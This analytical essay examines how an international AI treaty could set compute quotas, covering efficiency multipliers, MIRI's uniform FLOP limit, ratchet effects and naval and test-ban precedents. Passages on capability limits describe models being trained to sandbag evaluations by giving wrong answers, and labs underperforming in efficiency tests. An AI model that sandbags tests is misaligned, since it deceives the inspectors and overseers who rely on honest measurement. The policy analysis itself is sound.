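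Both companies have since dropped these triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, and an additional analysis when the company releases a model it judges significantly more capable. The policy now mentions effective compute only in an example that explains what a doubled rate of AI progress would mean.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to other systems that could reach a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI tests for these capabilities directly. It notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which makes training compute a poorer guide. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, uses compute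 thresholds because the law uses them.

The companies had an easier problem than treaty negotiators would have. Each compared its new models with its own older ones, had full access to both, and used the result only to decide when to run more tests. If the estimate was off by a factor of two, the tests came somewhat early or late. In a treaty, the same error would give one state twice its rival's effective compute.

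### A training run to measure the multiplier

Negotiators could apply Anthropic's definition to two rival labs. Inspectors would first train several models of different sizes with a published method and record how the score on a set of secret tests rises with FLOP. Each lab would then train one model with its own best methods and a fixed budget, perhaps 10²³ FLOP, which takes 1,000 H100s about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. The results give each lab's efficiency:

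lab's efficiency = FLOP the published method needs for the same score ÷ FLOP the lab used

If the published method needs 6 × 10²³ FLOP to match the leader's model and 3 × 10²³ FLOP to match the laggard's, the leader's efficiency is 6, the laggard's is 3, and the efficiency multiplier is 2. Under a quota in effective compute, the laggard could then use twice as many FLOP as the leader.

Secrecy is an obstacle even if both labs are honest. A lab's advantage lies in its code, data and training settings, and it would have to use all of them in a run that a rival state helps supervise. Scher and Thiergart discuss a possible safeguard for tests of finished models. Some chips have a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both, although current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. A training run is harder to protect because the code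 is secret and the other side can't approve it without reading it. Inspectors would also have to know whether the training data came from a stronger model, since the count would not include that model's FLOP.

Deliberate underperformance is a worse problem. A lab that appears less efficient gets a larger allowance, so both labs have a reason to use older methods in the test than they use afterwards. They can do this without hiding chips or falsifying records. OpenAI treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways of using it. A reference run likewise gives only a lower bound on what a lab can achieve with its budget.

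Inspectors could compare a lab's measured efficiency with the models it sells. If a lab has used 10²⁵ FLOP but sells a model that should have required 3 × 10²⁵ at the lab's measured efficiency, it probably hid some of its efficiency from inspectors. This check requires a reliable FLOP count, and a lab could evade it by keeping its best models for internal use. Labs would have an incentive to hide their efficiency for as long as the agreement lasted.

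The multiplier also depends on the size of the run. In the earlier illustration, it doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. If a test at 10²³ FLOP showed a multiplier of 2, the true multiplier at 10²⁶ would be 16, and the laggard would get only an eighth of the compute it needed. Testing at full size would avoid this error, but each lab would have to use much of its quota on the test and would produce the kind of model the agreement is supposed to restrict.

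The multiplier would also depend on the choice of tests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was much closer to the best American models on general benchmarks than at breaking into software. A test of mostly general questions would give Moonshot a multiplier near 1, while a test focused on hacking would give it a much higher multiplier and so a larger quota. Each state would therefore argue for the tests on which its models do badly.

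### Limiting capability directly

An agreement could avoid the multiplier by forbidding any model that scores above a certain level on agreed tests. It would then not matter how efficiently a lab had trained the model. But a developer would want a low score, and could train a model to give wrong answers in a test. When a model does this, OpenAI calls it sandbagging, and plans either to find a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

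Inspectors would also need to know that the model they test is the one the state uses. Scher and Thiergart think protected chips could help confirm this, but warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so even an honest test of the right model may miss important abilities. A capability limit, like a limit on training FLOP, also doesn't restrict how many copies of a model a state runs, so the agreement would need to limit chips or inference too.

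### Which differences can a unit include?

A quota unit can include a difference between states if inspectors can measure it without relying on the tested state to do its best. Peak speed and memory bandwidth meet this condition because they are properties of the chip, which inspectors can check on a sample. Utilisation depends on the owner's effort, so a unit can include it only as a rough fixed weight. A limit on FLOP used makes this weight unnecessary but requires a reliable count of those FLOP. Training methods don't meet the condition, because a lab controls how well it does in any test of them.

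In the example, a correct weight for Ascends would let State B own about 255,000 950DTs instead of 191,000. State A's advantage in training would fall from a factor of 2.5 to 1.9, the same as under a limit on FLOP used. The remaining advantage comes from A's better methods, and the parties could offset it only by negotiating different quotas.

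## Should quotas vary from one actor to another?

Negotiators could give State B a larger quota to offset State A's better methods, which are worth a factor of about 2. Whether B, A or neither has a good claim to a larger quota depends on what the quota is for.

### Danger, power and benefits

Suppose the parties want to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, D, measured in effective compute with B's methods as the reference. The highest safe limit on a training run is then different for each actor:

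limit in FLOP = D ÷ algorithmic efficiency

If D is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and A is twice as efficient as B, A must stay below 10²⁵ FLOP and B below 2 × 10²⁵, so the actor with the best algorithms needs the lowest limit. A single dangerous model could defeat the purpose of these limits. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few, and that its owner might be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

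These limits assume that B keeps its inferior methods. If B learned A's methods and used its whole allowance, it would reach 4 × 10²⁵, twice the dangerous level. A cautious limit depends on the best methods an actor could obtain, not the ones it has now. Methods spread between rival labs, so this standard is similar for all of them. Safety therefore gives only weak support for a higher limit on B, though it strongly supports a low limit on A.

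If the purpose is a balance of power, the two states may disagree about which balance they want. B may want parity, which requires a quota larger than A's by the efficiency multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, B would get two-thirds of the total. A may want to preserve today's balance, in which the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Carbon markets have a formula that preserves existing shares, called grandfathering, which Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe:

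allowance = scaling factor × past emissions

If a compute quota used past compute in the same way, with one scaling factor for both states, each state's compute would shrink by the same proportion and A would keep nine-tenths of the total.

If the purpose is to share the benefits of AI, need matters more than efficiency. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so dividing a quota between the two by population would give China 80 per cent. A state with inefficient methods needs more compute to provide the same service, but giving it a larger quota would reward waste.

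| Purpose | Basis for dividing the total | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity in capability | efficiency, with a multiplier of 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Today's balance of power | present compute, 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Shared benefits | population, 1 to 4 | 20% | 80% |

An equal split matches none of these purposes, but it lies between the extremes, which may make it easier to agree on.

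### Why adjust?

Under a uniform limit, the same number of FLOP can give A a model that can disable a power grid and B one that can't. Limits adjusted for efficiency would hold both to the same level of risk.

B also has to be willing to sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if it serves their security and economic interests. A fixed quota prolongs A's lead, from four months to ten in the earlier example, and a larger quota would compensate B for the longer lead.

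An agreement may also be less stable if a state expects to stay behind for decades, because that state has more reason to hide chips, steal models or withdraw. Scher and colleagues' draft lets a party leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it might see a rival's lasting lead in AI as such an event.

Adjusting quotas for differences in methods would make the agreement attractive to China, but it could lead the United States to refuse to sign. Equal quotas would already take away the United States' lead in chips, and the adjustment would then give it half as much compute as China.

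### Why have one rule for everyone?

A single limit is simple because inspectors only have to compare a FLOP count with one number, and nobody has to negotiate a multiplier that could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 4. States are also legally equal, so a rule that gives one of them a smaller quota invites the charge of discrimination. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows different checks for different data centres, so that military sites can keep their secrets, but they warn that even this could hurt the agreement if states see it as unfair.

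Under a uniform limit, a lab also doesn't have to show anyone how efficient its methods are, and it keeps whatever it gains by improving them. Bornstein and Bedi think such incentives work, and argue that American export controls pushed DeepSeek to develop designs that use less compute.

Whether this reward is desirable again depends on the quota's purpose. More efficient training helps if the quota is meant to save energy or spread benefits, but it works against a quota meant to prevent dangerous models, because it lets a lab build a more capable model without exceeding the limit. Barnett concludes that the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve, and that at some point a single consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model.

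Counting rules that apply to everyone can remove some differences without testing anyone's algorithms. Under the definitions in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the training compute of a distilled model includes the compute used to train the larger model whose outputs it learned from. A Chinese lab that trained on an American model's answers would have to count the American model's training FLOP as well, a figure it might not know. Other parts of the definitions favour the side with more chips. Trial models that developers train and then discard on human judgment don't count, so a lab with spare compute can try many versions and declare only the one it keeps.

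### The ratchet effect

Regular adjustments create a further problem, familiar to economists from central planning. Planners often raised a factory's target after a good year, which gave managers a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs the reward for good performance now against harder targets later. A quota that shrinks when its owner becomes more efficient creates the same trade-off.

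Suppose a state with an efficiency of 1 may use 100 units of FLOP a year. It could spend 60 units in the first year on research that would double its efficiency from the second year on. The table shows how much effective compute it would have left for its models over five years.

| Decision and response | Quota in years 2 to 5 | Effective compute over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 100 | 500 |
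| Research, quota halved from year 2 | 50 | 440 |
| Research, quota halved from year 4 | 100, then 50 | 640 |
| Research, quota cut by a quarter from year 2 | 75 | 640 |
| Research, quota never changed | 100 | 840 |
| Research, improvement hidden | 100 | 840 |

A full and immediate adjustment leaves the state with 440 units, compared with 500 if it had done nothing, so it will either skip the research or hide the result, which is worth 400 units if nobody finds out.

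If the quota cut is delayed by two years or is only half as large, the research becomes worthwhile again, but the state would still gain 200 units by hiding it. Only a quota that never responds to efficiency removes the reason to hide. For example, the parties could fix an adjustment factor when they sign and never change it. Each side would then have a reason to look inefficient during the negotiations, but not afterwards.

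This works only if the parties believe the factor will stay fixed. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that planners usually don't commit to a way of revising targets, and that this is crucial to the ratchet effects seen in practice. In their model, a planner doesn't know whether a firm is highly productive, so a productive firm may imitate an unproductive one in the first period to get easier terms in the second. To get the firm to reveal what it can do, the planner may have to offer terms that look too generous in the short run. An AI agreement could make the kind of commitment that planners usually don't, by giving each side a veto over changes to its own quota.

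It is uncertain how strong the ratchet effect would be between states. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments on employers and workers, but the effects nearly disappeared when they introduced labour market competition. This offers little reassurance about quotas, because a state can't take its efficient labs to a rival treaty with better terms. However, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that the tests used in earlier research can detect the effect where there is none.

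If the purpose is to slow AI, a rule that discourages research into better methods may be useful. The danger is that labs would hide their improvements, and inspectors would then underestimate what a lab can do with its quota. A fixed factor avoids this but goes out of date. If everyone's methods improve by 3× a year, a limit that was safe at the start allows 243 times as much effective compute after five years. A fixed limit can therefore keep AI safe for long only if something else limits algorithmic progress.

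### MIRI's uniform limit

No published proposal seems to set quotas by the quality of an actor's algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight agreements, and the four that forbid training above some number of FLOP each set one number for everybody. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a common threshold. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme comes closest to individual quotas, because it includes an "assistance factor" that a regulator can set for each company. But they suggest using this factor to reward clean energy or stop companies from moving abroad, not to make up for weak algorithms, and their scheme covers running models rather than training them.

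Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI is the most developed alternative that sets one limit for everyone. It forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and tries to stop algorithms from improving rather than adjusting for improvements. Exceptions depend on what the model is for rather than who trains it; for example, the agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for self-driving cars or medical technology if neither the United States nor China objects.

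MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. It calls its threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. The usual method of forecasting a model's performance from its compute can't establish whether this is true, because it assumes that algorithms and data stay the same.

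The safety margin also has to cover any progress made before the agreement takes effect. MIRI imagined it taking effect within one or two years. After two years of progress at 3× a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the original methods. At 60× a year, it would match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the highest ceiling in any of the proposals, so the margin could be gone before the agreement starts.

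From then on, the draft would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Before such a run, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Anyone who secretly found a better method could use it only in runs below 10²² FLOP or on hidden chips. MIRI also takes the risk of assuming that 10²² FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence, even with such a method.

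The approved list would probably narrow the gap between A and B. B's inspectors would see any secret technique that A used in a monitored run, so A would have to reveal its best techniques or do without them. The draft therefore lacks one of the usual advantages of a uniform limit, that labs can keep their secrets. Still, the inspectors' task would be easier than testing efficiency, because they would only need to check whether a technique is on the list, not how much compute it saves. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations, provided that nobody can trick it.

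Scher roughly estimates that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a rate of 3× a year would fall to 1.1× or less, and the efficiency multiplier between states would change very slowly. But small experiments would be hard to stop. Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable, and about half of the recent innovations that Barnett studied could be developed on a cluster of that size.

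Under MIRI's proposal, the technical body could propose a new FLOP limit at any time, but the United States and China would each have a veto. In an emergency its director could change the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that thresholds in treaty proposals are generally expected to change as algorithms improve. The vetoes in MIRI's proposal would let the leading state block such a revision even if its own methods had made the old limit unsafe. They would also protect a state that reveals an improvement, because its rival couldn't lower the limit alone.

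Under the draft, states could keep running the models they already have, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The best American models would therefore stay ahead of the best Chinese ones, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, presumably because American labs could no longer extend that lead.

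### Does a limit set for the leader overburden everyone else?

A common limit low enough to be safe for the most efficient actor is lower than safety requires for the others. With a multiplier of 2, State B loses half of the FLOP it could safely use in a run. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, halving a model's compute lowers its capability by about as much as the best models gain in two and a half months. The loss is about five months of progress with a multiplier of 4, and more than eight months with a multiplier of 10, which is possible for countries without a leading lab.

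For the best Chinese labs, this burden is small compared with the limit itself. If MIRI's draft allowed China twice as much, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek still couldn't repeat the training of V3, a model from 2024. The correction is also small compared with the uncertainty about what is dangerous, since the proposed ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000. If the efficiency of training methods grows 3× a year, it doubles in less than eight months. A delay of that length in the negotiations would therefore change the risk at a given limit as much as the gap between A and B does.

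A lower limit is also more expensive to enforce because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, more actors are able to break it. This expense comes from adapting the limit to the leader's methods, and allowing B a little more would hardly reduce it.

One limit for everyone is therefore the better choice for a ceiling on single runs. If the quota is instead a share of total compute, B gets less from everything it does with that quota, including medical and industrial uses that pose little danger. Safety doesn't justify that loss, so B has a fair claim to compensation, which need not be a larger quota.

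### Sharing, trading and paying

A could sell B better chips. As with smuggled chips, this would help B most under a quota in chips and least under a limit on FLOP used. Scher and colleagues treat access to chips as a reason to join the agreement. In their draft, sales of AI chips are normally approved between parties and refused to outsiders. Sharing the machines that make chips is riskier, because a state could use them for many years after leaving the agreement, whereas chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Every transfer of these machines would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China.

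If A shared all its methods with B, the same FLOP limit would mean the same capability for both, and nobody would have to measure the efficiency multiplier. But A couldn't take the methods back if B left the agreement, and they could spread to others who might use them on hidden chips. Scher lists preventing the spread of algorithms and data as one possible way to support a research ban, and the MIRI draft forbids parties from sharing prohibited research. A could share the benefits more safely by letting B's citizens and companies use A's finished models, but B would then depend on A for the service, and A would have to watch for distillation.

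States could also trade parts of their quotas. Bornstein and Bedi describe how this could work for inference, with allowances based on a benchmark:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Suppose two companies each produce a billion answers, the benchmark is 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer and the assistance factor is 1. Each gets 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that needs only 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer can sell a fifth of its allowance, and one that needs 1.2 × 10¹⁵ has to buy the same amount. The efficient company earns money from its better methods, whereas a capability-adjusted quota would have the opposite effect.

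Letting states trade training quotas would probably make their capabilities more unequal. A gets more from each FLOP than B, so it can afford to pay more and would tend to buy quota from B, which would gain money but fall further behind. If A could then use everything it bought in a single run, trade would also make a dangerous model more likely, so a market would also need a ceiling on the compute used in each run.

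Side payments avoid this problem because they leave the quotas unchanged. A could pay for B's power stations, or for the extra chips B needs to do the same work. In the earlier example of a 58-day training run, B's chips cost $8.9 billion more than A's. Negotiators could agree on such a sum without knowing anything about either side's algorithms, and A could stop paying if B broke the rules. Money compensates well for higher costs or lost economic benefits, but it is a poor substitute for parity if B mainly fears that A will use its better models against it.

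## Did naval powers agree to weigh ships by quality?

Warship limits are the closest historical test of a quota adjusted for quality. Between 1922 and 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their fleets by tonnage, found that equal tonnage didn't mean equal strength, and looked for a formula to correct for the difference. They never agreed on a general formula, but their 1930 treaty set one exchange rate between two kinds of ship.

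### What a ton measured

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It set national tonnage totals in the ratio 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with 1.66 each for France and Italy. According to *Summary of Treaty Provisions*, from an American navy data book, Britain and the United States were each allowed 525,000 tons, so Japan was allowed 315,000. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

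Nobody derived these ratios from an estimate of fighting value. As Braisted (1991) recounts in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the American secretary of state asked in 1921 for a "yardstick" of naval strength. The General Board, a group of senior admirals who advised the navy secretary, answered with a plan to build up to a million tons each for Britain and the United States. The secretary of state instead proposed that everyone stop building at about half that level. To get Japan to accept the smallest of the three shares, the United States compensated it outside the quota by promising to build no new fortifications or naval bases in the western Pacific.

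The treaty's unit was standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018) describes this definition as a compromise. American ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than Italian ones. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had less weight left for guns and armour. Excluding fuel removed part of this disadvantage while keeping the same rule for everybody. An American ship would still have been somewhat weaker than an Italian one of the same tonnage, presumably because the weight of the larger hull needed to hold the fuel did count.

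The ton itself wasn't uniform. In March 1929 a government spokesman told the House of Commons that ships already complete in 1922 had kept their old tonnage ratings (Hansard 1929). Two years earlier, the Americans had learned that Britain's capital ships came to about 604,000 tons because the British had measured them in an older unit. According to Braisted, the true ratio was therefore closer to 6:5:3.

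Tonnage also left out age, speed, armour and guns. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, describes an imaginary battle the Board used to make this point. Four of the latest American battleships faced Britain's new *Nelson* and *Rodney* and two older British ships. The Board concluded that *Nelson* and *Rodney* would sink all four American ships while those ships fought the older pair.

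### Why the Geneva conference failed

Cruisers are smaller warships that scout for the main fleet and protect merchant shipping or attack it. The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number. Navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits, and TIME called them a new type of super-cruiser. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of these heavy cruisers, and Japan was building or planning eight.

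The three powers met at Geneva that summer to extend the limits to cruisers. The United States proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain. It wanted to be free to use its allowance on the largest cruisers, because it had few Pacific bases and needed ships that could travel far without refuelling. Britain had bases all over the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted at least 70 cruisers, most of them small. Seventy cruisers within a 300,000-ton limit would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each. Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's leading expert on arms limitation, calculated that the British programme would have come to 600,000 tons.

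Britain therefore proposed to limit the number of heavy cruisers and restrict all others to 6-inch guns and 7,500 tons, later 6,000, according to Hansard (1927). The Americans refused. They feared having to build ships that didn't suit them, and they feared that Britain could also arm its merchant ships with 6-inch guns. Britain had five times as many large merchant ships fit for conversion to cruisers as the United States did.

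Both governments said they accepted the principle of equality, but a limit in tons would have favoured the United States and a limit on heavy cruisers would have favoured Britain. The conference ended in August 1927 without a treaty. By February 1929, Congress had raised the number of American heavy cruisers built, under construction or authorised to 23.

### The yardstick

In February 1929 Jones suggested that the State Department break the deadlock with a formula that would value light cruisers with 6-inch guns relative to a standard 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate to a League of Nations disarmament commission, publicly proposed such a yardstick in April, a few weeks after Herbert Hoover became president. TIME reported that Hoover had devised an algebraic formula for exact comparisons, and that Gibson would show it in confidence to any country that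 asked, but neither Britain nor Japan asked. Gibson may have had no formula to show, since according to Price, Hoover didn't ask for Jones's until June.

In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), Secretary of State Henry Stimson told the British in July that the formula should include displacement, guns and age. He left out speed and protection, which he thought followed from the other factors, and didn't expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety".

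Jones proposed this formula:

E = D × A × G

E is the ship's fighting value, D is its displacement in tons, A is a factor for age and G is a factor for guns. A new ship has an A of 1, which falls by 0.02 a year to 0.6 after 20 years. G is 1 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. Jones set the two gun factors close together because crews could load and fire 6-inch guns by hand much faster, and the smaller guns were just as effective at normal battle ranges.

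The General Board objected to comparing different classes of ship at all, since each had different tasks. If the government insisted on a formula, the Board wanted to leave out guns, because every extra factor would cause more disagreement. On 1 August it recommended E = D × A, with its own factor for age:

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) ÷ K

Here n is presumably the ship's age in years. The Board took K from a table. Braisted reports that under this method a cruiser kept half its value after 20 years, which implies a K of 972 at that age. The next table uses the same K throughout to compare the two formulas.

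| Ship | Value by Jones's formula | Value by the Board's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruiser, 10,000 tons, new | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light cruiser, 7,000 tons, new | 6,720 | 7,000 |
| The same light cruiser after 10 years | 5,380 | 6,020 |
| The same light cruiser after 20 years | 4,030 | 3,500 |

The formulas differ by more than a tenth for older ships. This mattered because most of Britain's cruisers were already in service, while most of America's were planned but not built, so a formula that cut a ship's value faster with age let Britain claim more tons.

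The two governments differed much more over guns. A new heavy cruiser was worth 10,400 tons of new light cruisers under Jones's formula. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, thought a large cruiser equalled two and a half to four and a half small ones, as Fanning (1994) reports in *Peace and Disarmament*. If each small cruiser displaced 6,000 tons, the size Britain had proposed at Geneva, MacDonald's ratio made a large cruiser worth 15,000 to 27,000 tons of small ones.

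Each side's estimate served its interests. A low value for 8-inch guns let the United States have more heavy cruisers within its allowance, and a high value let Britain demand many light cruisers in return. American admirals rated the 8-inch gun much higher when asking for ships. One member of the Board told Stimson that its range was "overwhelmingly superior", and another had written that a 6-inch cruiser had zero chance of beating an 8-inch one.

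### Why no general formula was adopted

Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, said openly that he expected a joint commission of naval experts would fail to agree on a yardstick, according to the newspaper report *Dawes’ Naval “Yardstick”*. The Americans planned for each country to work out its own yardstick and then compare it with the others. But Jones and the Board kept the values in their formulas secret from the British, so the two sides mostly bargained over numbers of ships.

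They made quick progress this way. In late July MacDonald suggested 18 heavy and 20 light cruisers for the United States, and 15 heavy and 45 light ones for Britain. In August he cut Britain's total from 60 cruisers to 50, and the British figure soon settled at 339,000 tons.

On 11 September Hoover called the Board to the White House and had its secretary calculate how many cruisers the United States would need to match this fleet. Using displacement and age, the secretary arrived at 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing light cruisers and five new light ones. Adding the factor for guns reduced the number of new light cruisers from five to four and a half. Hoover took this as the Board's definition of parity, but that afternoon the admirals said they had only confirmed his arithmetic. That evening they signed a revised report, with 21 heavy cruisers and five new light ones, but still thought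 the yardstick unsound.

By then the U.S. State Department thought the only point in dispute was the type of three American cruisers. The Board wanted 21 heavy cruisers and MacDonald would accept 18. Dawes put the remaining difference at 30,000 tons out of 2.4 million, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). MacDonald wanted the lower number mainly to limit how many heavy cruisers Japan could claim, which had little to do with the fighting value of American ships. He calculated that 23 American heavy cruisers, the number Congress had authorised, would have entitled Japan to 16, one more than Britain. With 18, Japan might settle for 12. Even a yardstick that compared British and American ships exactly couldn't have solved this problem.

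Critics also used the formula. *Powers Navy Strength* reported that in December the British naval journalist Hector Bywater used an American yardstick to argue that the United States was already ahead of Britain in everything except small cruisers. Negotiators gave up on the idea of a yardstick soon after the London Naval Conference opened in January 1930. Fanning writes that the American and British delegates agreed on 3 February that one was impossible. The next day Stimson spoke of its "futility", and Jones replied that he had meant it only for particular building programmes at a particular time.

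### The exchange rate in the London Treaty

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set separate limits for heavy cruisers, which had guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, which had guns of up to 6.1 inches. Britain could have 15 heavy cruisers, the United States 18 and Japan 12. Naval Gazing (2019) gives their light cruiser limits as 192,200, 143,500 and 100,450 tons, respectively.

Two articles allowed exchanges between classes. Article 17 let countries transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the allowance for the class that received it, with no adjustment for quality. Article 18 applied only to the United States. For each of its last three heavy cruisers, it could choose to build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. A heavy cruiser counted as 10,000 tons, so the conversion factor was:

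15,166 ÷ 10,000 = 1.52

One ton of heavy cruiser was therefore worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser. This is well above Jones's 1.04 and near the bottom of MacDonald's range. But the number probably didn't come from any estimate of fighting value, as the totals show:

| | Heavy cruisers | Heavy tonnage | Light tonnage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
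| United States, no exchange | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| United States, all three exchanged | 15 | 150,000 | 188,998 | 338,998 |

If the United States exchanged all three ships, its total would match Britain's to within two tons. The negotiators seem to have started from the 339,000 tons agreed for Britain, subtracted the tonnage of 15 American heavy cruisers and the American allowance for light cruisers, and divided the remaining 45,500 tons by three. The United States could choose between a fleet with three more heavy cruisers than Britain's and a fleet almost identical to Britain's.

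The exchange also changed each side's interests. The United States gained from valuing heavy cruisers low when negotiating how many it could have, but from valuing them high when negotiating what it would get for giving them up. Britain could accept a generous rate because it wanted the United States to have fewer heavy cruisers.

### How far the precedent reaches

The negotiators set this factor after political leaders had settled the balance between the two fleets. Hoover and MacDonald had deliberately kept the talks in civilian hands, and Hoover chose as chief naval adviser an admiral who disagreed with the General Board about cruisers. Every member of the Board later testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it by 58 votes to 9. The leaders could tolerate an inexact balance because they didn't expect to fight each other. An American diplomat explained in a telegram from the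 summer of 1929 (U.S. State Department, *500.A15a3/105*) that MacDonald disregarded any possibility of an Anglo-American war and so saw no need to balance the fleets exactly. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called the agreed parity a fiction, but one that didn't matter if both countries kept their promise not to go to war.

The factor also applied to only three ships, less than a tenth of American cruiser tonnage. Any navy could tell the two classes involved apart by their guns. Measuring tonnage was harder, and Naval Gazing names Japan's *Mogami* class as probably the worst violator of the limits.

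Technical progress made even the comparison of guns uncertain. According to Fanning, the General Board compared the 8-inch gun with the 6-inch gun on existing American cruisers, while its opponents meant a new 6-inch gun that fired faster. The treaty also let light cruisers grow to 10,000 tons, as large as heavy ones, so a ton of light cruiser could become more valuable while the exchange rate stayed the same. None of the formulas included aircraft. The Board's members told Stimson that aircraft posed little threat to battleships, while the assistant navy secretary for aeronautics thought one aircraft carrier could match five cruisers.

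The nearest equivalent for compute would be a fixed exchange rate between named types of chip, like the weights for Ascend and Nvidia chips discussed earlier. The naval formulas offer no precedent for correcting for differences in training methods. The nearest naval counterpart to training methods is a navy's skill in using its ships, which neither Jones nor the Board tried to quantify.

The yardstick was also not used in the settlement with Japan, the country American naval planners thought they were most likely to fight. Japan wanted 70 per cent of American cruiser strength instead of the 60 per cent in the Washington ratio. An American senator and a Japanese diplomat worked out a compromise in private, apparently without consulting the naval staff. Japan got exactly 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and two-thirds as many heavy cruisers.

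## Have states accepted correction factors in other agreements?

The exchange rate for American cruisers covered three ships. Four later agreements faced similar differences on a larger scale, and two of them use correction factors. One is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited the size of American and Soviet underground nuclear tests. The other is the Vessel Day Scheme, through which a group of Pacific island states limits tuna fishing. The two agreements without correction factors are SALT I (1972), which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited the tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

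| Agreement | What was unequal | Who had the information | What the parties agreed | How they check or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban | how well the rock at each test site carries seismic waves | each state knew the true size of its own tests | 150 kilotons for both, and later a joint experiment to settle the correction | seismometers and exchanged data |
| Vessel Day Scheme | how much a boat can catch in a day | anyone can measure a boat's length, but owners know their equipment best | a day's fishing costs 0.5, 1 or 1.5 days, depending on length | hourly position reports |
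| SALT I | Soviet lead in launchers, American lead in warheads and bombers | each could see the other's launchers, but not the warheads inside a missile | unequal launcher limits for five years, without a formula | satellites |
| CFE | quality of tanks and aircraft | each side had its own assessments, some of them secret | equal numbers, with every tank counting as one | inspections on site |

### The rock under the test sites

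The Threshold Test Ban forbids underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The US Senate didn't consent to the treaty until 1990, but the US and Soviet governments said from the start that they would keep to the limit.

American experts had no access to Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded more than 2,000 kilometres away. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains how. Analysts first measured the height of the waves on the recording and converted it into a magnitude, as they do for earthquakes. They then used this formula to find the yield:

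M = A + B × log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The analysts had fitted the constants A and B to explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada, along with some French tests in the Sahara.

The bias correction was necessary because the rock under Nevada is geologically young and very hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. Seismologists estimated the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude using surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock.

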